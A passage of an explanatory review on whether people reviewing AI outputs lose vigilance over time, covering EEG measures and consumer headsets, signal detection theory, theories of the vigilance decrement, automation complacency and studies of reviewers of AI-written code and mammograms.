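# EEG measures of vigilance in people who review AI outputs, and the limits of consumer headsets

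## What must a reviewer of AI outputs keep attending to, and what does an EEG headset record?

Vigilance is the ability to sustain attention over a long period in order to detect rare events. People who review AI outputs depend on it because most of what they read is sound and serious errors are rare. Electroencephalography (EEG) records small voltages at the scalp that arise from brain activity. Researchers have long used it to look for failing attention in drivers, pilots and air traffic controllers, and companies now sell EEG headsets to the public. It is hard to determine whether such a headset could show that a reviewer of AI outputs has stopped paying attention.

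In a hypothetical eight-hour shift, a reviewer approves or rejects 300 AI-drafted items, such as replies to customers or summaries of medical notes. Six of them (2%) contain a serious error. Without breaks, the reviewer has 96 seconds per item, and if the errors are evenly spaced, one arrives about every 80 minutes. Items with errors look as finished as the rest, so the reviewer has to read all 300 closely enough to notice a wrong dose or a refund that company policy forbids.

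Rejecting an item that contains an error is a hit, approving one is a miss, and rejecting a sound item is a false alarm. Suppose a reviewer checks 300 items in a shift, six of which contain errors, and rejects four of those six along with nine of the 294 sound items. The hit rate is 67%, the false-alarm rate is 3%, and 289 of the 300 decisions (96%) are right. Because a reviewer who approved everything unread would be right 98% of the time, overall accuracy is close to useless for this job, and hits and false alarms need to be counted separately. One more miss would lower the hit rate from 67% to 50%, so a single shift is weak evidence of how well anyone was attending. A reviewer with a low hit rate may be bad at telling errors from sound items (low sensitivity, written d′) or may want a lot of evidence before rejecting anything (a strict response criterion, written c).

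### States of attention

Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, distinguish vigilance from arousal and alertness, which support it. Arousal is the bodily state of being awake and reactive, and alertness is its psychological side, a general readiness to respond. Neither is directed at anything specific, whereas vigilance is attention to a particular kind of rare event, so a reviewer can be wide awake but not vigilant. Hemmerich and colleagues also distinguish vigilance from sustained attention by intensity. Driving down an empty highway calls for vigilance, while driving through rush-hour traffic in a city calls for sustained attention. Reviewing AI outputs fits neither example well, since errors are as rare as events on the highway but the reviewer has to read continuously.

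The vigilance decrement is the fall in detection, or the slowing of responses, as time on a task goes by. In the example it might show up as three errors caught before lunch and one after. (With three errors in each half of the day and four hits in all, chance alone would put three of the hits before lunch one time in five.)

Researchers use "vigilance" loosely. Hemmerich and colleagues note that neurophysiologists use it for a position on the range from over-excitement through relaxed wakefulness and drowsiness to sleep. An EEG paper about vigilance may therefore be about sleepiness. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, report that researchers still use the word interchangeably with sustained attention, alertness and arousal, and that after more than 75 years of research they still dispute what causes the vigilance decrement.

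A lapse is a short period in which a person fails to process the task. It can happen in the first ten minutes, whether or not a long-term decline is under way. Laboratories mostly identify lapses by unusually slow responses. *Investigating the role of attentional effort in the efficacy of goal-setting* traces this practice to the psychologist Bills, who picked out responses that took more than twice a person's average time and found that they became more frequent as the work went on. The method works when every response should take about half a second, but it works poorly for review, where someone who spends three minutes on one item may have lapsed or may be looking something up.

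Lapses of attention can involve mind wandering, the common experience of having thoughts unrelated to the task. In the experiment reported in *Predicting lapses of attention with sleep-like slow waves*, 26 people pressed a key for most of the faces or digits on a screen and held back for certain ones. When researchers interrupted them at intervals to ask where their attention was, they were focused on the task about 48% of the time, thinking about something else roughly 40% of the time, and thinking about nothing about 12% of the time. They failed to hold back on about a third of the trials that called for it. These errors were scored as false alarms because people pressed when they shouldn't have. In the 300-item shift, the equivalent error is a miss, because a reviewer responding automatically overlooks an exception. Comparing error rates across such studies therefore requires checking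 whether each task calls for people to respond to the exceptions or hold back.

Drowsiness lies between relaxed wakefulness and sleep. *Understanding mental fatigue and its detection* defines mental fatigue as tiredness from long periods of demanding mental work. ISO's standard *Ergonomic principles related to mental workload* (2017) distinguishes fatigue from similar states by what ends them. Mental fatigue needs rest, while "reduced vigilance", which the standard places in monitoring and inspection work with little variation, passes quickly once the task changes. A fatigued reviewer therefore needs a break, but an under-stimulated one may only need other work for a while. The standard also makes reduced activation part of reduced vigilance. Hemmerich and colleagues instead attribute the vigilance decrement to a loss of directed focus and treat falling arousal as an influence on it, so on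 their account even a good measure of sleepiness would not be a measure of vigilance.

Rivas-Vidal, Calvo Cordoba and colleagues (2026) found in *Differentiating linked cognitive states under task demand and sleep restriction* that drowsiness and fatigue can even move in opposite directions. Forty people, mostly firefighters, police officers and military personnel, did easy and hard versions of the same tasks. In one task, the N-back, they had to say whether a digit matched the one a set number of steps earlier. On a scale from 0 to 1, their average drowsiness rating was 0.44 in the easy version and 0.19 in the hard one, while their average fatigue score rose from 0.38 to 0.44. The fatigue result is weaker evidence because the score included ratings of how demanding the task was. The drowsiness result doesn't have that problem, and it is more relevant to a job that consists mostly of approving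 items that have nothing wrong with them.

### What the electrodes pick up

EEG voltages come from the cortex, the brain's outer layer. They arise from postsynaptic potentials, the voltage changes in a nerve cell that receives a signal. These last 10 to 20 milliseconds, long enough to overlap and add up across neighbouring cells. The spikes that nerve cells use to send signals are larger, but *Review on solving the forward problem in EEG source analysis* gives their length as about 0.3 milliseconds, too short for them to coincide. The pyramidal cells of the cortex lie parallel to one another and at right angles to its surface, so their fields reinforce each other instead of cancelling out. *Concurrent fNIRS and EEG for Brain Function Investigation* reports that tens of thousands of cells must be active together to produce a signal at the scalp.

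An electrode is a conductor that touches the scalp. Voltage is a difference between two points, so the amplifier measures the voltage between each electrode and a reference electrode, which often sits on an earlobe or on the bone behind the ear. Any change in voltage at the reference affects every channel, and two devices with different references record different voltages from the same head.

These voltages are small, usually tens of microvolts (millionths of a volt), and many other sources produce larger ones. An artefact is any part of the recorded signal that does not come from the brain. Blinks, jaw movements, heartbeats, loose electrodes and nearby electronics can all cause artefacts. Niso, Romero and colleagues (2023), in *Wireless EEG*, warn that artefacts are most troublesome when they vary systematically with the condition under study. Rivas-Vidal and colleagues cite earlier work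 in which people blinked more when drowsy or fatigued, so if an EEG measure rises as a reviewer tires through the afternoon, it may reflect blinking rather than brain activity.

The 10–20 system, which dates from 1958, gives standard names to electrode positions on the scalp. Technicians place 21 electrodes at steps of 10% or 20% of the distance between landmarks on the skull, such as the point between forehead and nose and the bump at the back of the head, so that positions correspond across heads of different sizes. Acharya, Hani and colleagues explain in *Guidelines for Standard Electrode Position Nomenclature* that the letters in the names mostly come from the lobe of the brain underneath: F for frontal, T for temporal, P for parietal and O for occipital. C marks the central positions, although the brain has no central lobe (Wisconsin Sleep Cohort guide, 2021). Odd numbers are on the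 left, even numbers are on the right, and z stands for the midline. For example, Fz is on the midline over the frontal lobes, Pz is on the midline further back, and O1 is at the back left. A denser scheme, the 10–10 system, adds positions with combined letters such as AF7.

An electrode's position name identifies a place on the scalp, not the source of the signal in the brain. Ismail and Karwowski (2020), in *Applications of EEG indices for the quantification of human cognitive performance*, list low spatial resolution, artefacts and long preparation as the three main drawbacks of EEG. Its main strength is that it tracks the timing of brain activity precisely.

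Software separates the recorded signal by frequency, the number of times per second (hertz, Hz) that it rises and falls. The ranges that matter most for vigilance are theta (about 4–8 Hz), alpha (8–12 Hz) and beta (13–30 Hz). The strength of the signal within a range is its band power. An EEG index is a single number computed from band powers and used as a sign of a mental state. The boundaries between ranges are conventions that vary. Ismail and Karwowski end alpha at 13 Hz, while *Concurrent fNIRS and EEG for Brain Function Investigation* ends it at 14 Hz and starts beta at 15 Hz, so two programs can compute different values of "alpha power" from the same recording.

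The alpha rhythm is narrower than the alpha band. The clinical glossary that Strigaro, Bisulli and colleagues (2022) translate in *Traduzione e adattamento alla lingua italiana del glossario dei termini* limits the term to waves of 8–13 Hz over the back of the head in a waking person. The rhythm is clearest when the person is relaxed with eyes closed, and it weakens with visual attention and mental effort. A stronger alpha rhythm is therefore an obvious candidate for a sign of inattention, but a reviewer who closes their eyes to think will also produce one.

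### From brain research to a device at work

Neuroergonomics, a term proposed by the psychologist Raja Parasuraman, is the study of the brain at work and in everyday life. Dehais, Karwowski and Ayaz (2020), in *Brain at Work and in Everyday Life as the Next Frontier*, date the field to the very end of the twentieth century and trace its roots partly to research on vigilance and attention. Ismail and Karwowski reviewed 143 EEG studies in the field, and more than half assessed people who were operating a vehicle, which is very different from reading AI-drafted text.

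A system that applied such findings during a shift would be a passive brain–computer interface, which estimates a user's state from brain signals without asking the user to do anything. An active interface uses signals that the user produces on purpose, for example to steer a device. Ronca, Longo and colleagues (2026), in *Passive brain-computer interfaces*, see real progress towards everyday use, but they describe EEG signals as noisy, unstable over time and specific to each person. *Rethinking Brain–Computer Interfaces for Soft Robotic Systems* describes the estimates as continuous, probabilistic and dependent on context, and better suited to adjusting a system than to issuing firm commands. By that description, they would be suitable for slowing the queue when a reviewer's attention is probably low, but not for throwing out an hour of the reviewer's decisions.

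EEG equipment comes in two broad classes. Research-grade systems are built for scientific recording, with documented electrodes and amplifiers and access to the raw data. *Brain Signal for Secure EEG Biometric Authentication* describes them as having 32 to 256 channels, low-noise amplifiers and live checks on the contact between electrode and skin. Consumer headsets usually have a few electrodes, either dry or wetted with saline, and supply ready-made scores. One of the first, Emotiv's EPOC, began as a hands-free device for video games. Dry electrodes are attractive for workplace use because they cut preparation from 30–45 minutes to under five, according to *Mapping EEG Metrics to Human Affective and Cognitive Models*. However, Dehais and colleagues warn of significant discomfort from dry electrodes after an hour, and the shift in the example lasts eight hours.

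A wireless headset can belong to either class. Niso and colleagues compared 48 wireless devices from traditional EEG companies and start-ups, and could not get every specification they wanted, even by writing to the manufacturers.

### Four links between a voltage and a missed error

Suppose the reviewer wears a consumer headset and its app shows a low attention score. A supervisor can conclude from this score that errors are getting through only if four separate inferences hold.

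The score an app computes from the headset's voltage readings has to reflect brain activity. If it rises and falls with blinks, jaw tension or a slipping electrode, it is not an EEG measure, even if the app calls it one.

A change in an EEG index reliably indicates lost attention only if other mental states don't produce the same change. Rivas-Vidal and colleagues note that earlier studies tied changes in alpha and theta activity to fatigue, drowsiness, mental workload and mind wandering. A reviewer working hard on a difficult item and a reviewer daydreaming could therefore both show changes in the same bands.

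A measure of a reviewer's mental state can indicate missed errors only if that state makes the reviewer detect fewer of them. In a second experiment, Rivas-Vidal and colleagues tested 27 people in the evening, let them sleep for about two hours, then woke them and tested them again. Drowsiness during the N-back task rose from 0.30 to 0.43, but accuracy barely changed (0.93 before, 0.92 after), and several scores on a simulated cockpit task improved. Practice from the evening session probably helped, and the tasks were short, so the result does not show that drowsiness is harmless. It does show that measuring drowsiness accurately is not enough to determine how many errors a reviewer misses. Dehais and colleagues similarly consider mental workload too unspecific to give a reliable assessment of degraded performance. Fully attentive reviewers can also miss errors, since they will approve a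 wrong dose if they do not know the right one.

A result that researchers obtained with a laboratory gel cap applies to a consumer headset only if it still holds with a few dry electrodes, often in other places on the head. For example, an index that depends on the signal at Pz, a site on the midline toward the back of the head, is of no use on a headset with no electrode near there.

The headset can show when errors are getting through only if every one of these links holds. Excellent electrodes do not help if drowsy reviewers catch as many errors as alert ones. A close laboratory relation between alpha power and missed errors does not help if the score on the reviewer's screen comes mainly from the forehead muscles.

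## Why do people detect fewer errors the longer they watch?

The psychologist Norman Mackworth published the first major laboratory study of this question in 1948. Hemmerich and colleagues recount that he was commissioned to find out why British Air Force operators missed German submarines on airborne radar. Instead of radar, he used a clock-like device with a six-inch pointer that moved one step a second around a plain white surface. Occasionally the pointer jumped two steps at once, and the observer had to report each double jump. Shalev's *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking* gives the rate as 12 double jumps in 20 minutes, and Gizmodo's *How one man beat the Mackworth Clock* as about 12 per half-hour. At either rate, observers had to report no more than about 1% of the pointer's movements.

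In the two-hour watch, observers caught about 85% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and just under 75% in the second. After that the rate fell only slightly. When observers took a 30-minute break after the first half-hour, their performance recovered fully. In another condition, they also watched a display on which an aircraft supposedly entered a danger zone. Mackworth told them to expect more signals there, but this made no difference.

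A third group watched the clock while waiting for a telephone message, which came after an hour and encouraged them to try harder. Waiting for the call lowered detection overall, but the message raised it sharply. Shalev calls the message motivating, while Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, count the call as an interruption and report that urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. Because the call both interrupted and encouraged the watchers, the result doesn't show which of the two raised detection.

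Later studies mostly agree that the decline is steepest early. In *Predicting Human Performance III*, Teichner (1972) pooled detection rates from 37 studies. For stationary signals, he found a small loss that was essentially complete after about 35 minutes. He attributed the larger losses with moving signals partly to tired eyes. He also complained that researchers averaged their results over periods of 10 to 30 minutes, which hid the part of the curve where detection changes fastest. In some newer tasks, the decline appears within three minutes. Shalev considers it an open question whether declines over minutes and over an hour are the same phenomenon.

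The smooth curve is also an average over many people. Hemmerich and colleagues cite work showing that individual records rarely follow it, so time spent watching is a poor guide to when a particular person's attention will fail. The psychologist Hancock has objected that laboratories create the decrement by imposing an artificial monitoring task on people. Hemmerich and colleagues reply that detection also gets worse with time among drivers of automated cars and in military surveillance.

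### How a cautious observer and an inattentive one miss the same errors

Signal detection theory, which psychologists began applying to vigilance in the early 1960s, separates lower sensitivity from a stricter criterion as causes of a fall in hits. Each item gives the observer some evidence that an error is present. Items with errors give more of it on average, but the two bell-shaped distributions of evidence overlap. Sensitivity (d′) is the distance between their centres in standard deviations. The response criterion (c) is the observer's threshold for reporting an error, measured from the midpoint between the centres. The formulas are:

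d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −½[z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is about 0.84 and z(5%) is about −1.64. A c of zero means the observer is not biased toward either response, and a positive c means the observer is reluctant to report errors.

Suppose a reviewer's hits fall from 80% to 65% during a shift while false alarms fall from 5% to 3%. Sensitivity falls only slightly, from about 2.49 to 2.27, while the criterion rises from about 0.40 to 0.75. The change in criterion alone would have lowered hits to 69%, and the change in sensitivity alone would have lowered them to 77%, so most of the loss comes from the reviewer becoming more cautious about flagging errors.

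The same fall in hits could come about in other ways:

| Situation | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the shift | 80% | 5% | 2.49 | 0.40 |
| The case above | 65% | 3% | 2.27 | 0.75 |
| Only the criterion changes | 65% | 1.8% | 2.49 | 0.86 |
| Only sensitivity changes | 65% | 11.7% | 1.57 | 0.40 |
| The reviewer approves 19% of items without processing them | 65% | 4.1% | 2.13 | 0.68 |

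In the last row, the reviewer is as sensitive and as willing to report errors as at the start, except during lapses. But the formulas make the reviewer appear less sensitive and more cautious because of those lapses. Klein and Feltmate make the same point about times when an observer looks away or daydreams.

Only the false alarm rate distinguishes caution from lapses here, and in the 300-item shift the difference between 3% and 4.1% is about three false alarms. The distinction matters for EEG monitoring because a monitor might detect lapses, but there is no obvious reason its readings would change when an alert reviewer becomes more cautious.

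### Which tasks produce a larger decline

People become more cautious about reporting signals when signals are rare. In a 1969 experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, Baddeley and Colquhoun showed people a row of six disks every two seconds and asked them to report when one disk was slightly larger. A larger disk appeared on between 2% and 36% of trials. People's criterion for reporting one became somewhat stricter over time, more so when larger disks were rarer, but their sensitivity did not change.

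One explanation is that people begin by expecting too many signals and gradually correct themselves. Craig analysed 30 published studies and found that observers at first reported more signals than there were, then reported fewer, approaching the true number. Experimenters may have caused some of this, because, as Teichner noted, signals were usually much more frequent in practice sessions than in the test that followed. A reviewer who trained on a batch full of errors could make the same adjustment on the first day of real work.

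Detection can decline even when signals are fairly common. In *Target Probability, Response Demands, and the Vigilance Decrement*, a conference abstract, 56 people watched a stream of images and responded to those that stayed on the screen slightly longer. These longer-lasting images made up 10%, 15% or 20% of the stream, and detection still clearly declined.

A fast event rate harms performance most when people also have to compare each item with something in memory. Parasuraman tested this in 1979 with sounds that came 15 or 30 times a minute. In one task, listeners had to notice when a tone was slightly louder than usual, so they had to remember the usual loudness. In the other, they listened for a tone inside a burst of noise, which they could do without remembering earlier sounds. Sensitivity fell only in the memory task at the fast rate. Hit and false-alarm rates fell in all four conditions,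 which suggests that listeners became more cautious regardless of the task.

A 1995 meta-analysis by See and colleagues found that the loss of sensitivity was much more widespread. It covered 138 conditions from 42 studies, and the average effect size was 0.71. Event rate still mattered, but its effect depended on what people were comparing with a remembered standard. For physical features such as brightness, the predicted loss grew from almost nothing at the slowest rates to about 1.0 at the fastest. For symbols such as digits, faster rates slightly reduced the loss. Research on memory load more generally is also mixed. Hemmerich and colleagues cite one study in which extra load enlarged the decrement if it involved the same sense as the vigilance task, and others in which it had no effect.

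The decline can also be larger when people don't know where a signal will appear. In *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, Gyles, Yamani and McCarley discuss an experiment in which people looked for an occasional lowercase letter among capitals. Performance dropped more when the letters appeared in unpredictable places away from the centre of vision, or with distracting letters around them, than when they appeared alone in the centre. Gyles and colleagues suspect that the limits of eyesight explain this more than attention does, because letters are harder to make out at the edge of vision and when other letters surround them.

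Hemmerich and colleagues add that sleep loss worsens the vigilance decrement, especially in demanding tasks, and that people do better when they set their own pace.

### Does sensitivity really fall?

The dispute goes back to 1963, when two experiments reached opposite conclusions. Broadbent and Gregory concluded that people adopt a stricter criterion over time. Jane Mackworth and Taylor, who asked people to spot brief pauses in a moving clock hand, found a drop in sensitivity. Klein and Feltmate point out that hits did not decline in Broadbent and Gregory's study, which makes it weak evidence about why hits decline. By 1977, a review by Swets had supported Broadbent's side, finding that a stricter criterion explained at least part of the decline in detection in almost every study, and often all of it. Where sensitivity did fall significantly, it fell by about 20%. A meta-analysis by See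 and colleagues then shifted opinion toward the sensitivity explanation.

In 2016 Thomson, Besner and Smilek argued that much of the apparent loss of sensitivity was an artefact of very low false-alarm rates. A real loss of sensitivity lowers hits and raises false alarms, while a stricter criterion lowers both. If observers already make almost no false alarms, that rate can barely fall, so growing caution mainly lowers hits and looks like a loss of sensitivity.

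Suppose an observer's true sensitivity (d′) stays at 3.5 while the criterion (c) rises from 1.0 in the first half of the watch to 1.5 in the second. Hits fall from 77% to 60%, and the true false-alarm rate falls from 0.3% to 0.06%. If each half contains 200 non-signals, there is about an even chance that the observer makes no false alarms in either half. Because z(0) is infinite, researchers substitute a small number, such as half a false alarm in 200. With that number in both halves, the formula gives a d′ of 3.56 in the first half and 3.06 in the second, an apparent drop of half a unit even though true sensitivity didn't change.

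Thomson and colleagues tested their argument by having people watch a stream of words for the names of four-legged animals. For one group, some of the other words named animals without four legs, which caused more false alarms. When the researchers counted all responses, sensitivity appeared to fall over time. When they compared only responses to the two kinds of animals, the criterion still became stricter, but sensitivity no longer appeared to fall.

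Fraulini (2017) defended the older view in *A critical examination of research theoretical underpinnings discussed in Thomson et al*, arguing that Thomson and colleagues ignored large parts of the literature. Klein and Feltmate agree with this criticism and note that it applies mainly to short, easy modern tasks.

Teichner concluded in 1972 that signal detection measures were unsuitable for vigilance data, partly because false alarms were so rare. In *Beyond detection rate*, Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) recommend using tasks that produce more false alarms. The psychologist Jerison objected to an earlier version of this advice because false alarms are normally rare when people keep watch, and a task that provokes them may no longer measure the same thing.

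A newer method varies how obvious the signal is and plots how often people report it at each strength, which usually produces an S-shaped curve. If people become more cautious, the curve moves sideways, and if they become less sensitive, it becomes less steep. If their attention sometimes lapses, the top of the curve drops because they miss some of even the most obvious signals. The bottom of the curve shows how often they guess that a signal is present. A hit rate and a false-alarm rate are two numbers, so they aren't enough to estimate all four quantities.

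McCarley and Yamani (2021, *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*) used this method with 99 young adults and found evidence of greater caution, lower sensitivity and more lapses. Most later work with the method has not confirmed the loss of sensitivity. Klein and Feltmate describe a reanalysis of a large earlier dataset in which lapses explained what had looked like a decline in sensitivity. In a preregistered study, Inman, Sato and colleagues (2023, *Bias and Lapses Control Vigilance Decrement but Not Sensitivity, Again*) found that caution and lapses accounted for most of the decrement. McCarley, Gyles and colleagues (2026, *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement*) found changes in caution, lapses and guessing but not in sensitivity. Skinner, Cook and colleagues (2026, *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*) similarly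 found that the criterion shifted.

*Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* reports a set of experiments from August 2026 in which sensitivity (d′) fell by a large amount over 18 minutes among people who received no feedback (an effect size of 1.09) and by much less among those who did (0.40). The study calculated d′ from hits and false alarms, so lapses in attention may account for some of the fall.

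The decline may be smaller when the task depends on judgement instead of eyesight or hearing. Gyles and colleagues showed people four three-digit numbers at a time, for 1.5 seconds, and asked whether the numbers came from a group with a different average. From the first four minutes to the last four, people lapsed more often and guessed "yes" less often, but they also estimated the averages more precisely. These changes partly cancelled out, so detection changed little.

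On present evidence, caution and lapses explain more of the decline in detection than a loss of sensitivity does. But Klein and Feltmate think it is unjustified to conclude that sensitivity never declines. They recommend using methods that avoid the false-alarm problem to repeat the older comparisons between types of task.

### What causes the decline?

Resource theories hold that keeping watch is hard work and draws on a limited supply of attention, which a demanding task uses up faster than the person can replace it. Harder tasks should therefore show a steeper decline, and rest should help. Hemmerich and colleagues cite several studies in which greater demands did make the decline larger, and the effect of Mackworth's break is also consistent with these theories.

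However, if people detect fewer errors because a mental resource has run out, money should not restore their performance. *Strategy and Motivation, Rather Than Fatigue, Drive Age‐Related Differences in Sustained Attention* (Hanzal, Learmonth and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Reteig and colleagues offered people a bonus after an hour on a task, and performance partly recovered. In Hanzal and colleagues' own experiment, 34 people spent about 45 minutes pressing a button for most digits and holding back for two of them. They felt more tired by the end but performed no worse, although the breaks between blocks may have helped.

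One possible reply is that the brain keeps a reserve of energy as glycogen and uses it only when the reward is worth it. Hemmerich and colleagues think this idea needs more evidence. The idea also makes the theory harder to test, because the theory would then fit a recovery as easily as a continued decline.

According to underload theories, monotony bores people until they respond mindlessly, so performance should decline most on easy tasks, and variety should help. In some experiments, people did worse on an easy task than on two tasks at once, and better when the task was more varied or engaging. But other studies found larger declines on harder tasks, which is evidence against a pure underload theory. A compromise is that both too little and too much demand cause a decline. One experiment found a marked decline at low and high demand and none in between, but other work has not always reproduced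 this. Unless researchers define moderate demand in advance, the compromise can fit almost any comparison between an easy task and a hard one.

According to mind-wandering theories, attention also shifts from the task to the person's own thoughts. *Examining the association between vigilance and mind wandering* reports a study of 310 students who did a ten-minute online task. Accuracy fell by about 7%, and ratings of mind wandering rose by about 26%. Students whose mind wandering increased more tended to lose more accuracy, with a correlation of −0.48 between the trends in mind wandering and accuracy.

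The correlation between mind wandering and the vigilance decrement doesn't show that one causes the other, and an experiment has changed each separately. Martínez-Pérez, Andreu and colleagues (2023), in *Vigilance decrement and mind-wandering in sustained attention tasks*, gave 78 students an easier or harder task and applied either a weak electric current or a sham treatment to the front left of the head. Task difficulty affected only the vigilance decrement, and the current affected only mind wandering. The groups were small, but the result is hard to explain if mind wandering is the only cause of the decrement.

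It also counts against the resource-control theory, in which mind wandering is the mind's default state. In this theory, the supply of attention stays constant, but executive control, the ability to keep attention on a chosen goal, weakens over time. Scores on separate tests of executive control should then fall along with detection. Hemmerich and colleagues cite one study with a small correlation between the two declines and another with no decline in executive control. They also consider the theory's explanation of why control weakens to be rather abstract.

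Opportunity-cost theories offer a more specific explanation. People weigh the benefit of continuing against the other things they could be doing or thinking about, often without being aware of it, and a dull task gradually comes to seem less worthwhile than the alternatives. Rewards and interest should therefore slow the decline. The effect of the bonus in Reteig's experiment fits this prediction, and so does the effect of Mackworth's telephone message, if it worked by motivating people. But Hemmerich and colleagues report that rewards during a watch improved performance only briefly.

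Lupiáñez and colleagues cite the study of 310 students as evidence that the decline comes from motivation rather than depletion of mental resources. Mind wandering rose less in the more motivated and interested students, and their response times stayed steadier. But their accuracy, which matters most for catching errors, did not hold up significantly better.

Sharpe, Horne and Blacker (2026), in *Ergonomics Must Take Cognitive Capacity Seriously*, argue that attention has biological limits that motivation cannot reliably override. They point out that even experienced meditators eventually do worse on objective tests. They accept that motivation has a modest effect and that the evidence does not prove that the limit is fixed.

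In their September 2026 editorial, Lupiáñez and colleagues conclude that no single theory accounts for the decrement and that several causes probably interact. The theories are also hard to compare because they often explain different effects. Mind wandering can explain lapses, while a gradual correction of exaggerated expectations better explains caution. Many experiments report only hits or reaction times, so they can't show whether lapses or caution changed.

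The decline may involve more than one process. Hemmerich and colleagues distinguish executive vigilance, the ability to pick out rare signals and decide how to respond, from arousal vigilance, the ability to keep reacting quickly. Caffeine and exercise have affected the two abilities differently. In the Psychomotor Vigilance Test, a common test of arousal vigilance, people only have to press a key as soon as a timer starts. Reviewing depends mainly on executive vigilance, so slower reactions on this test are only indirect evidence that a reviewer would miss more errors.

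## Does attention decline in the same way when people review AI outputs?

Mackworth's observers had to find every double jump themselves, whereas a reviewer of AI outputs checks work that a machine has already done, usually well, and may come to rely on the machine. Researchers use the term complacency for monitoring an automated system less closely than one should. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people miss failures.

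Forty people flew a simulated aircraft on a computer for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine watched for system malfunctions, and they had to catch any that the routine missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some people, either low or high, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes with the automation, people whose routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures than the others. But when monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently, regardless of the routine's reliability.

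The single-task result isn't what we would expect if monotony alone caused complacency, because vigilance usually fails when people watch a display and do nothing else. Complacency appeared when other work competed for people's attention and the automation behaved predictably. A programmer who approves AI-written code between meetings and messages is in a similar position. Someone who only reviews is closer to the single-task condition, and their attention may fail for other reasons.

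### How reviewing differs from watching a clock

*Human Cognition Through the Lens of Social Engineering Cyberattacks* suggests that people may become more likely to download malware as they work through an email inbox. It also points out that many laboratory vigilance tasks are boring and undemanding, and raises the question of how far their results apply to offices. Reviewing AI outputs differs from Mackworth's task in several ways that could matter:

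| Feature | Mackworth's clock | Review of AI outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Pace | One movement a second | Usually up to the reviewer, within a quota |
| Second look | Impossible | Possible until the reviewer decides |
| Signal | The pointer moves twice as far as usual | A wrong fact, a broken rule or an omission |
| Judgement | Seeing | Reading, reasoning and looking things up |
| Type of error | Known in advance | Often unknown |
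| Suggested answer | None | The output itself, which looks finished |

The effect of a lapse in attention depends on the pace of the task. In the Mackworth clock test, an observer who drifts off for two seconds can miss a double jump and has no way to go back to it. Someone reviewing AI outputs can reread a paragraph after drifting off for ten seconds, provided they notice the lapse. A strict quota removes much of this advantage.

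People can miss most targets when a machine sets the pace and targets are rare. In the laboratory task described in *Neural signatures of vigilance decrements predict behavioural errors before they occur*, people who had two targets in each block of just under two minutes missed 40% of them at first and up to 76% by the end. People who had 16 targets per block improved, missing 29% at first and about 17% by the end. The figure for any one block is imprecise when it contains just two targets, but the two groups' miss rates clearly moved in opposite directions.

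In breast screening, targets are far rarer still, but readers choose their own speed and breaks. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues analysed how 360 experts read mammograms from more than a million women in England (*Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, 2024). About 1% of the women had cancer, so at an average of 69 seconds per woman, an expert came across one case in about two hours of reading. The share of cancers detected did not fall over 200 women read without a break of 20 minutes or more. Over the same stretch, reading time fell from 74 to 55 seconds per woman, and the share of women recalled for further tests fell from 4.7% to 3.2%.

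The experts' criterion became stricter while their sensitivity (d′) stayed about the same. A stricter criterion normally reduces hits, but these experts may have started out recalling many women with minimal signs of cancer, so that the stricter criterion mostly removed false alarms. In part of the data, two experts read the same women's cases in opposite orders, and both became faster and recalled fewer women as they went on, so the change was not simply due to later cases being easier.

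Other evidence from real workplaces is sparse. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describe a Norwegian study of 148 radiologists in which, over the first 100 cases, cancer detections fell by 5% and false alarms by 19%. They also describe an airport study in which baggage screeners worked either the usual 20 minutes or up to an hour with breaks when they wanted them. The two groups detected simulated threats about equally well.

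Not all of this can be credited to self-pacing, because the experts also differed from laboratory volunteers in training and in what was at stake. They could also stop when they felt tired, so we can infer little from their results about a reviewer who has to get through 300 items by the end of the day.

Results from the number task by Gyles and colleagues suggest that reasoned judgement may also decline less over time than perception. Reviewing is more varied than that task, so it should be less monotonous, but it also takes more effort. Theories of the vigilance decrement differ on whether monotony or effort matters more.

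Observers who know what a double jump looks like can compare every movement with one remembered standard. Reviewers of medical summaries might have to notice a wrong dose, a mix-up between two patients or a missing allergy, which leaves nothing on the page to see. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete Python programming tasks with an AI coding agent that sometimes introduced a hidden defect. In one task, 8% of participants fixed the defect, compared with 75% in a task where the billing code ignored refunds. Running the supplied example again did not expose the refund defect, but entering a charge and an equal refund did, because the balance should have been zero.

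That range is much wider than the drop of about ten percentage points that Mackworth found in the first hour. An experiment on how review changes over a session would therefore need errors of similar difficulty early and late, because differences between errors would otherwise hide the effect of time.

The decline seen in the laboratory is most likely to carry over to review work that resembles a laboratory task, such as checking thousands of AI-written product descriptions for a banned claim. In such work, short, similar items arrive at a fixed rate, and reviewers look for one known kind of error and can't choose when to take breaks. The decline is less likely to carry over when people review varied items at their own speed. Reviewers could grow more cautious in both kinds of work, since people who read mammograms do too.

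Nobody seems to have tested directly whether people detect fewer errors as a session of AI review goes on. Searches of preprints and medical literature in December 2026 found no such experiment. The closest study is by Dissanayake and colleagues, whose participants met one hidden defect in each half of a session. They fixed 28% of the defects in the first half and 51% in the second. But by then they had practised and had seen how their first solutions performed, so the improvement doesn't show that attention held steady. Smartwatch measures of heart activity and breathing suggested that arousal fell gradually during the session. A monitor that used falling arousal as a sign of worse review would therefore have indicated a decline, even though participants fixed more defects in the second half.

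### Approvals rise over months of reviewing AI code

AI coding agents submit pull requests, which are proposed changes to software that someone reviews before they take effect. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) looked for habituation among people who review these requests on the code-hosting site GitHub. The study compared the earlier and later reviews of 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten of the requests. The 11,429 reviews covered seven months of 2025.

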